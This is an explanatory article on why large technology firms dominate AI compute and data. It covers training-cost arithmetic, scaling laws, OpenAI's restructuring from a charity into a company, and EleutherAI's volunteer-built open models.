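# Large technology firms' advantages in compute and data, and what small non-profit AI projects can do

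## What building a large model takes, and who has it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It then chooses one, adds it to the passage and predicts again, and by repeating this it can write an essay, code or a reply to a question. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. The basic methods for building these models are public, but the most capable ones come from a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, because building them takes more computing power, data and skilled labour than most organisations can pay for.

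Universities, charities, volunteer groups and governments also build language models. Some want models that outsiders can examine. Others want models for languages or problems that bring in little revenue, or object to a few firms controlling such a widely used technology. How much these projects can achieve depends first on what resources a model requires and how much of each the large firms hold.

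### The stages of building a model

Developers first collect text from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, remove duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Preparing the text uses far fewer AI chips than training does, but it takes a lot of staff time. Firms with money and customers can also add licensed archives and private data to the text that anyone can download.

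Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, turns that text into a model. The model begins as a huge set of random numbers, its parameters. Training software feeds it a batch of text, checks how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. This stage mainly needs AI chips, which are processors that do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Most of them come from Nvidia. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the model and the text among thousands. These chips must exchange results at every step, so one broken chip can stall the rest. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, point out that such failures often need an engineer to step in, and that a university group may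 have nobody who can.

A pretrained model continues text, so when given an exam question, it may write four more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers written by people or by a stronger model (using a stronger model's answers is called distillation). Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training needs much less text than pretraining, but it also needs human raters, hard problems with checkable answers, and chips to generate all the attempts.

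Outside these stages, teams also use chips for experiments to choose data and settings, which can take more compute than the final training run. After release, every reply to a user takes further computation, called inference. The non-profit research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and training. If a non-profit publishes its model for download, the people who run it pay for most of the inference.

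### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A simple rule gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running total. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The rule leaves out part of the work of relating the tokens of a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N includes only the parameters in use.

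GPT-3, the model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that is still the standard for comparison, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, training GPT-3 would take about 219,000 H100-hours, or nine days on 1,000 chips. If each chip rented for $2.50 an hour, the bill would be about $550,000, which a well-funded academic group could pay.

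The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. On the same assumptions, that is about 350 million H100-hours, or 100,000 chips running for nearly five months, and renting them would cost about $870 million.

### Why more compute and data help

Developers score a model by its loss, a measure of its average surprise at text it did not train on: the less probability the model gave to the token that really came next, the higher the loss. Since 2020 researchers have trained hundreds of models of different sizes and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters and tokens increase. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted the curve in 2022 with this formula:

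L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

No model can get below E, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. The term with N is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for having too little text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results of real training runs.

These diminishing returns make sense given what text contains. Grammar and common facts appear in any large sample, so even a small model learns them early. Rare facts and unusual kinds of reasoning appear seldom, so learning them takes a lot of text to supply enough examples and a lot of parameters to store them. Each further addition of text contains more of this rarer material, which improves fewer predictions. The fitted exponents are close to 0.3, and at 0.3, ten times as much text only halves the data penalty.

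A laboratory can train a series of cheap models, fit a curve relating performance to compute, and forecast the result of an expensive run before paying for it. This makes it far easier to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run. But the curve flattens as compute increases, so a team with a tenth of the compute ends up with a model that is only somewhat worse.

Compute alone does not determine how well a model performs. Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the training methods its rivals had worked out by experiment. The formula describes how one training method performs at different scales. A better method improves results at every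 scale, but finding one also takes compute.

### Who has the money and the chips

After their October 2026 results, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together expected $720–740 billion of capital spending for the year, as EconoTimes reported in *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Capital spending is money for long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the machines inside them. The investor Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, has tracked the companies' forecasts through the year:

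| Company | January forecast for 2026 | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140+ billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640+ billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

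In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed the company's small cut on late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

These totals overstate what goes into building models. Much of the equipment serves cloud customers or ordinary products, and Amazon's total also covers its retail business. Its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. The spending strains even these firms. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter.

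Training runs have grown along with the budgets. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four- to sixfold. Some of that growth came from longer training times, which have increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects training times to stop increasing around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer runs make little economic sense. Any further growth in compute would then have to come from more or faster chips.

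For a project with a fixed annual budget, this growth matters more than any single total. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that AI chips have historically delivered about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. The project's compute therefore grows about 1.3-fold each year while that of frontier runs grows fivefold, so the ratio between them widens almost fourfold in one year and more than fiftyfold in three. Better training methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, which helps small teams, but large laboratories use them too.

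Five cloud and internet companies, the four above plus Oracle, owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from such firms. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories get only some of them. The rest run the systems that choose advertisements and posts and, at Google, also serve paying cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

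In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines by peak speed. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90 per cent range |
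|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Developers seldom disclose what chips they have, so the institute bases its estimates on electricity capacity, spending and press reports. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Accounting for faster chips, its compute grew about seventeenfold in those two years. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Still, the order of magnitude is reliable. A project with 1,000 H100s would have had about 1/1,700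 of the median estimate of OpenAI's compute.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI had concluded that these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. That conclusion depends on how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used about 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share was roughly half. A share under half is more likely, but not by much.

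A good deal of compute therefore lies outside the leading laboratories. It runs recommendation systems, second-tier language models, image generators and biology software, and anyone can rent some of it. But non-profits have to bid against other customers, and the price of a GPU-hour had already risen by about 30 per cent in 2026 by the time of the May analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. The share of compute outside the leading laboratories may also shrink. The institute gave a hypothetical example in which those two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would then hold about 80 per cent within five years.

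### How one advantage buys another

Large firms' money, chips, users and staff are harder to match because each helps the firm get the others. More compute lets a company train better models and serve more customers, and both bring in revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that by the autumn the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

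Customers give developers information as well as money. When people rate an answer, correct it or rephrase a question, they show the developer where the model fails and which tasks matter to them. OpenAI has around a billion users who can provide this feedback, while a laboratory with a few thousand must also pay people for it, ask volunteers or use what others have published.

Researchers go where they can run their experiments. When Meta began rebuilding its AI effort in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Few universities can match the pay, and none can match the supply of chips. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that companies that own data centres also give their researchers free or discounted computing, along with support from engineers who know the machines.

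The cycle can break, though. xAI built one of the largest data centres in the world, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic, which will pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of another. Chips that earn their owner too little go to a competitor with more customers. Despite having about a tenth of the world's AI compute, Meta was still trying to catch up with the leaders in May 2026.

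### How the universities fell behind

Universities once built most of the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the change using a database of about 650 notable machine-learning models. A model counted as notable if it advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or ranked among the most cited work of its period. The researchers left out models that qualified only through wide use or deployment, because companies with many customers would dominate that group. They then took the quarter of models that used the most compute relative to others of their time and sorted them by who built them.

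In the early 2010s academic laboratories produced around 65 per cent of this top quarter. By the early 2020s their share was about 10 per cent, and in 2022 industry-only teams produced around 81 per cent. The academic figures count only models that universities built alone, so they understate how many university researchers worked on large models. Joint projects made up roughly a fifth from 2012 onwards. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies alone built 16 and academic institutions alone built one.

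Money explains much of this, but Besiroglu and colleagues give other reasons. Large clusters need dedicated engineers, while doctoral research is usually the work of one person or a small group. Academics also have broader interests and may see little scientific novelty in spending heavily to make an established method slightly better, so a university's absence from the list of large models is partly a choice. They also found a notable number of the large non-industry models in China, where government-sponsored laboratories gave researchers funding and compute on a scale Besiroglu and colleagues call unrivalled.

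Later counts also show industry producing most models. Stanford HAI reports 95 notable models for 2025: 87 (91.6 per cent) from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, one from academia and two from other bodies. This count covers all notable models, not only the quarter that used the most compute. It relies on Epoch AI's database, where a model can also qualify by having over a million monthly users or costing over a million dollars to train, as Our World in Data notes in *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). Those criteria favour companies, so the 65 per cent figure for the early 2010s is not directly comparable with the single academic model of 2025.

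### What "behind" can mean

People often say that small projects are some amount of time behind the large firms. They may mean the hours of work a model takes, the months before others match the leaders, or the number of experiments a team can run in a month. One of these can rise while another falls.

Building a large model takes many hours of staff time to clean data, write software, keep a cluster running and test the result. Ten people with the same chips as a team of several hundred would still need far longer. Money can now replace some of this labour, because AI coding agents do some of the programming. OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices outsiders pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A non-profit can buy the same kind of help, but it must pay those prices from a much smaller budget.

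Calendar delay is the time between the best model reaching a score and another model matching it. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in cyber security, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. This finding covers one field and one company's model, so it does not establish the delay for non-profits. A short delay also does not imply similar effort, since later developers can use published methods and learn from the leading models' outputs. Because frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, staying six months behind takes more compute every year.

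The same arithmetic gives the number of experiments a team can run in a month. Suppose a team wants to compare two ways of filtering text by training a model of 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens for each. Each run takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (140 × 10^9) ≈ 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 4,100 H100-hours. A team with 100 H100s can do 17 runs in a 30-day month. A team with 100,000 H100s, well below what OpenAI had for research and training at the end of 2025, could do more than 17,000. The small team can instead train a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes only about 83 H100-hours and allows more than 800 runs a month. However, the filter that works better at that size may not work better in the full-size model.

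Companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, less than a tenth of it on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million respectively, also mostly outside final runs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a laboratory wants to be sure its method is right before it bets on a long pretraining run, according to Transformer. A team that can afford few experiments has less evidence that its method is right when it starts that run.

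### Levels of openness

How much an outsider can do with a finished model depends on what its developer releases. Some models are never released. Others are available only through an application, such as a chat website, or through an API, a paid interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted. The customer needs no AI chips to run the model, but the developer keeps it, sets the price and can change or withdraw it at any time. Researchers can study only its inputs and outputs.

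An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. People can run it on their own machines, inspect its workings and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot take it back. Some licences permit only non-commercial use, others allow most uses with conditions, and the most generous let anyone use, modify and share the model without restriction. Developers often call such models "open source", although they usually don't release the training data. Without the data, a researcher who finds that a model answers a test's questions correctly cannot check whether the test was in its training text.

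A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. With these, another team can trace an answer back to the text behind it, see how an ability develops across checkpoints, or change one part of the data or code and train again. Repeating the whole run still takes the chips, but the team no longer has to work out the method for itself. Few developers release this much. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had code under an open-source licence.

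## OpenAI's change from non-profit to company

OpenAI was using more computing power at the end of 2025 than any other developer in Epoch AI's estimates, but it began as a charity. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and nine others founded it in December 2015. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and to share the benefits widely. Within about two years the leading founders had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power this would take. People who argue that leading AI research needs investors often cite that conclusion.

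### The pledge and the donations

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence, includes a May 2015 message from Altman to Musk. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The idea of a company came up before OpenAI launched. Altman had proposed paying staff a non-profit salary plus stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran. Musk replied in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

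OpenAI began as a non-profit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, planned to raise $100 million for it. Elon Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. The backers included Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. Fortune (2015) reported that OpenAI promised to make its advances public and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in its first few years.

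Most of the pledged $1 billion never arrived. Tax filings show that the charity had received $133 million by 2021. OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. Other accounts of Musk's total range from $38 million, in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), to $44 million.

In 2016 OpenAI spent $7 million on its first 52 employees, or about $135,000 each. It could not offer them shares, and one founder, Wojciech Zaremba, turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of about $32 million. Google's DeepMind spent $442 million that year, 14 times as much. In the summer of 2018 OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2, using 128,000 ordinary processors and 256 graphics chips rented from Google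 for several weeks.

At the 2017 rate of spending, $133 million would have lasted about four years. Donations could therefore support the laboratory OpenAI already had, but not the much larger one its founders now wanted.

### What the founders thought they needed

The founders had learned from the Dota project in early 2017 that they would need far more compute than they had imagined. They estimated that AGI might require billions of dollars a year. In June, Musk wrote that they should find the least expensive way to stop compute from being a constraint. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied in July that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but that AGI could probably be built for less than $10 billion in hardware. Nobody knew how to build AGI, so his figure could easily have been wrong by a large factor. OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024.

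The founders considered three ways to continue, one of which was to create a company that could sell shares. By late 2017 they had agreed on this in principle, and Musk had set up a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. But Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The other founders refused because they thought giving one person absolute control would go against OpenAI's mission.

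Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, whose revenue would pay for the research. In February 2018 he wrote that no other path "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla had only a small chance. Google could fund DeepMind indefinitely from its existing business, and a merger would have given OpenAI a similar parent company. The other founders rejected the merger too, and Musk left the board that month, saying that OpenAI had no chance of success.

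That left the existing non-profit, which was already short of cash. Musk had withheld funding during the negotiations, and Hoffman had stepped in to cover salaries and operations. In December 2018 Musk told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI selected these emails and published them to defend itself against Musk. But the two sides agreed about the cost at the time. They disagreed about who would control the money, and Musk's own messages contain some of the bluntest statements that donations would not be enough.

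### How the capped-profit company worked

A charity has no shareholders, so it cannot raise money by selling a claim on its future profits. In March 2019 OpenAI got round this by creating a partnership, OpenAI LP, beneath the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) described how it worked:

1. Most of the staff moved to the partnership, which soon had about 100 employees. Investors bought stakes in it, and employees received stakes as part of their pay.
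2. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return. For the first round this was 100 times the investment.
3. Any return above the caps went to the non-profit.
4. The non-profit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's charter, its statement of mission, came before their financial interests.
5. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes, and only those without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts.

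TechCrunch calculated that a first-round investor who put in $10 million would reach the profit cap only after receiving $1 billion, so some observers doubted that the cap would make OpenAI different from other start-ups. Later investors negotiated their own limits. Altman said in 2021 that the cap, as a multiple of the investment, was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

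Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019, over seven times what the charity had collected in donations by 2021, and OpenAI moved its work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft invested another $2 billion by 2022. In January 2023 it announced a further $10 billion over several years, much of which OpenAI would spend on Azure. Part of Microsoft's investment therefore came back to it as cloud revenue. Microsoft held a non-voting minority stake in an OpenAI subsidiary.

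The non-profit's board still legally controlled the company, but when it dismissed Altman, it could not make the decision last. It removed him as chief executive in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in him. Five days later he was back in the job and the board had new members.

### The 2025 restructuring

By 2024 OpenAI's leaders wanted to attract much larger investments and saw the caps and the non-profit's control as obstacles. That December the board was considering a more conventional company alongside a non-profit arm, according to *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (Ghaffary, 2024). The non-profit would give up control in return for shares, and use the proceeds for charitable work in fields such as science and education. OpenAI argued that a successful company would leave the non-profit better funded, as quoted in Transformer's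 *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

Former employees and other critics objected to the plan in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that control of the company was worth more to the mission than any number of shares, and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. These officials oversee charities in their states, and either could have blocked the plan. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

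That concession carried a financial risk. Investors had supplied capital that donors would not, but those in the last two funding rounds could reportedly demand their money back if the non-profit's control did not end by certain dates. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* put the sum at $26.6 billion plus interest.

The two attorneys general approved a compromise in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. They divided ownership as follows:

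| Owner | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.3% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

The Foundation's share and Microsoft's fell by the same proportion, as happens when a company issues new stock. The Foundation's control does not depend on its share, because it appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them at any time. But in April 2026 all but one of the Foundation's board members also sat on the company's board, so they were responsible for supervising themselves.

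The restructuring also abolished the profit caps. Whether the non-profit gained or lost money depends on how much the company earns for its owners. If the caps had added up to $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing from the first trillion dollars of returns and everything after that. With a fixed 26 per cent share, it receives $260 billion of the first trillion and 26 cents of each later dollar. The old rules would have paid it more once total returns passed about $1.35 trillion. The non-profit therefore gave up most of its gains from an enormous success in exchange for a share of a more ordinary one. The caps were meant for an enormous success, as OpenAI had written in 2019 that it expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

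OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Much of that computing will serve customers, so the sum is not comparable with Sutskever's $10 billion for AGI. It still shows how far the company's plans have outgrown the founders' expectations. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. At that price a 22.5 per cent stake is worth about $190 billion, more than 1,400 times the donations the charity had received by 2021. The company filed for a stock-market listing in June, and Altman said in September that the listing would not happen before 2027.

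### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024 and moved the case to federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business that enriched them. He later asked the court to reverse the restructuring, remove Altman from the board and award any damages to OpenAI's charity. The Decoder (2026) reported the claim as $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. In a separate reply to one of Musk's filings, OpenAI said that Musk himself had agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017.

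The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Fortune (2026) reported. The jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

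Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge suggested that he would struggle because the deadline for suing is a question of fact, and Fortune quotes her as saying that substantial evidence supported the jury. The verdict left OpenAI's new structure in place but did not settle whether the founders had broken a promise or whether OpenAI had needed investors.

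### Did OpenAI need investors?

There is a strong case that OpenAI needed more money than donations could provide. Its research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, nearly 40 times all the donations it had recorded by 2021. None of the five developers that Epoch AI ranked by compute is a non-profit. In 2026, the board of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that builds open models, also pointed to the cost of such work.

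A non-profit could in principle pay for compute by selling services, but OpenAI needed the money before it had much to sell. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Investors will fund models at that stage in return for a share of later profits, and they will pay more as the prospects improve. Donors have no such reason to increase their gifts fivefold a year. A company can also offer shares to researchers, few of whom will turn down several times their market pay for long.

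Critics of the change reply that OpenAI needed billions only because it had chosen to race. OpenAI wrote in its 2019 announcement that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". Critics argue that it could have stayed smaller, studied the safety of other developers' systems and published what it learned. It had even said that, to avoid a competitive race, it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, with investors receiving nothing if necessary. The founders' answer, which goes back to Altman's first email, is that if someone was going to build AGI anyway, they wanted it to be someone other than Google. On that view, a small laboratory would not have served the purpose. The two sides disagree about whether having a good influence on AI requires building the most powerful systems, which OpenAI's accounts cannot settle.

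The critics have a stronger case about what OpenAI gave up in return for investors' money. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it was focusing exclusively on new technology, not commercial products. Its revenue for 2026 is about $50 billion. Around half of its safety researchers left in 2024, many complaining that safety had become less of a priority, and in 2025 twelve former employees told the court that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit roots. But investors are not to blame for every change. In an early email, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". The Foundation still appoints the company's directors, and it is now far richer than it would have been on donations alone.

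OpenAI's history is limited evidence of what philanthropy can fund. The $133 million is what one charity collected while the donor who had offered to cover any shortfall was fighting the other founders for control. It does not measure the most that donors would give, let alone governments. There is also no comparable OpenAI that stayed a non-profit. The history does show that famous founders and rich backers were not enough to keep this charity in a race with Google. The larger obstacle for a non-profit starting today is the growth in frontier spending since then, which would exist whatever OpenAI had done.

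OpenAI's record before 2019 is also relevant to less ambitious projects. It built its first two GPT language models while it was still purely a non-profit, on budgets that a large foundation could have covered.

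## EleutherAI and other volunteer projects on donated or pooled machines

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the model, so outsiders could use it only through an API. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a server on the chat service Discord for people who wanted to build an equivalent that anyone could download. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, and they worked unpaid in their spare time. The group called itself LibreAI at first, then EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty.

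### Who lent the chips

Leahy already had free access to TPUs, Google's own AI chips, through a Google programme for researchers. The group used them to train two small models called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on the Pile, a text collection that members had put together. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, the group thought of these models as practice and left them on a hard drive for months before releasing them in March 2021. Google did not explain why it was helping outsiders reproduce a rival's model. Import AI's *The scaling will continue until performance saturates* (2021), an issue of an AI research newsletter, called this silence "quite mysterious".

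In January 2021 CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, offered EleutherAI free use of enough GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", publish the weights, and distil the model into one that was cheaper to run. EleutherAI had already planned to do the last two. CoreWeave also had commercial reasons to help. Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, told members that the company was keen on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly", and when the model was ready CoreWeave offered it to customers through a new inference service.

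A worldwide GPU shortage then delayed CoreWeave's cluster. While EleutherAI's members waited, they used spare TPUs to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Training used 402 billion tokens and 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, according to the model's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) reported that the run used a 256-core block of third-generation TPUs for about five weeks.

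CoreWeave's cluster of 96 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, was ready in the second half of 2021. EleutherAI's members needed two weeks of trial and error to get its network working well, then trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, for 1,830 hours (76 days). Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) reported in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that training took 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens in total.

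### How close they came to GPT-3

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in several sizes. It did not confirm how large each one was, but Black and colleagues estimated that the version called Curie had 6.7 billion parameters and DaVinci the full 175 billion. They ran the same tests on these and on their own models, without giving any model worked examples first. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

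| Test | GPT-J (6 billion) | GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7 billion) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | GPT-3 DaVinci (about 175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 64.0 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
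| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-J performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of the same size. On the first six tests, GPT-NeoX scored between a quarter and half of the way from Curie to DaVinci. It did worst on factual recall, as expected of a model with fewer parameters to store facts in. Its lead in subtraction probably comes from its training data, the Pile, which contains a lot of mathematics.

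These comparisons depend on testing every model the same way. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, normally scores a model by the probability the model gives to the letter of the right answer. When EleutherAI scored the text of the answer instead, results rose by about as much as they would if a model grew from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. The group's testing software, the Evaluation Harness, later became the standard tool for comparing open models.

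The formula used earlier for GPT-3 gives GPT-NeoX's training compute:

6 × (20 × 10^9) × (472 × 10^9) ≈ 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP

GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23 operations, about five and a half times as many. EleutherAI's later history gives 400 billion tokens instead of 472 billion, which would lower the total to 4.8 × 10^22, but the hardware figures fit 472 billion better. The 96 chips each averaged 117 trillion operations a second, or 7.4 × 10^22 in total over the whole run. To save memory, the software discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, which raised the number of operations per parameter per token from about six to eight. At eight, the run's total is enough for about 460 billion tokens.

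EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021, about a year after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and it matched one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. The group released GPT-NeoX in February 2022, 20 months after the paper, but still had nothing as good as the full GPT-3. By then, larger companies had moved on to models with more than 500 billion parameters. Excluding mixture-of-experts models, GPT-NeoX was the largest model that anyone could download, but only the thirteenth largest known to exist.

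### Why the models were the size they were

EleutherAI's software could already handle 175 billion parameters by mid-2021, so the main limit was the supply of chips. At the speed CoreWeave's 96 A100s achieved, a run with GPT-3's compute would have taken about 14 months, while the group could train a 20-billion-parameter model in two and a half. Similarly, spare TPUs could train GPT-J in a few weeks. A group that rents chips can choose a model and then work out what it will cost, but EleutherAI had to fit its models to the chips available, without knowing when they would come.

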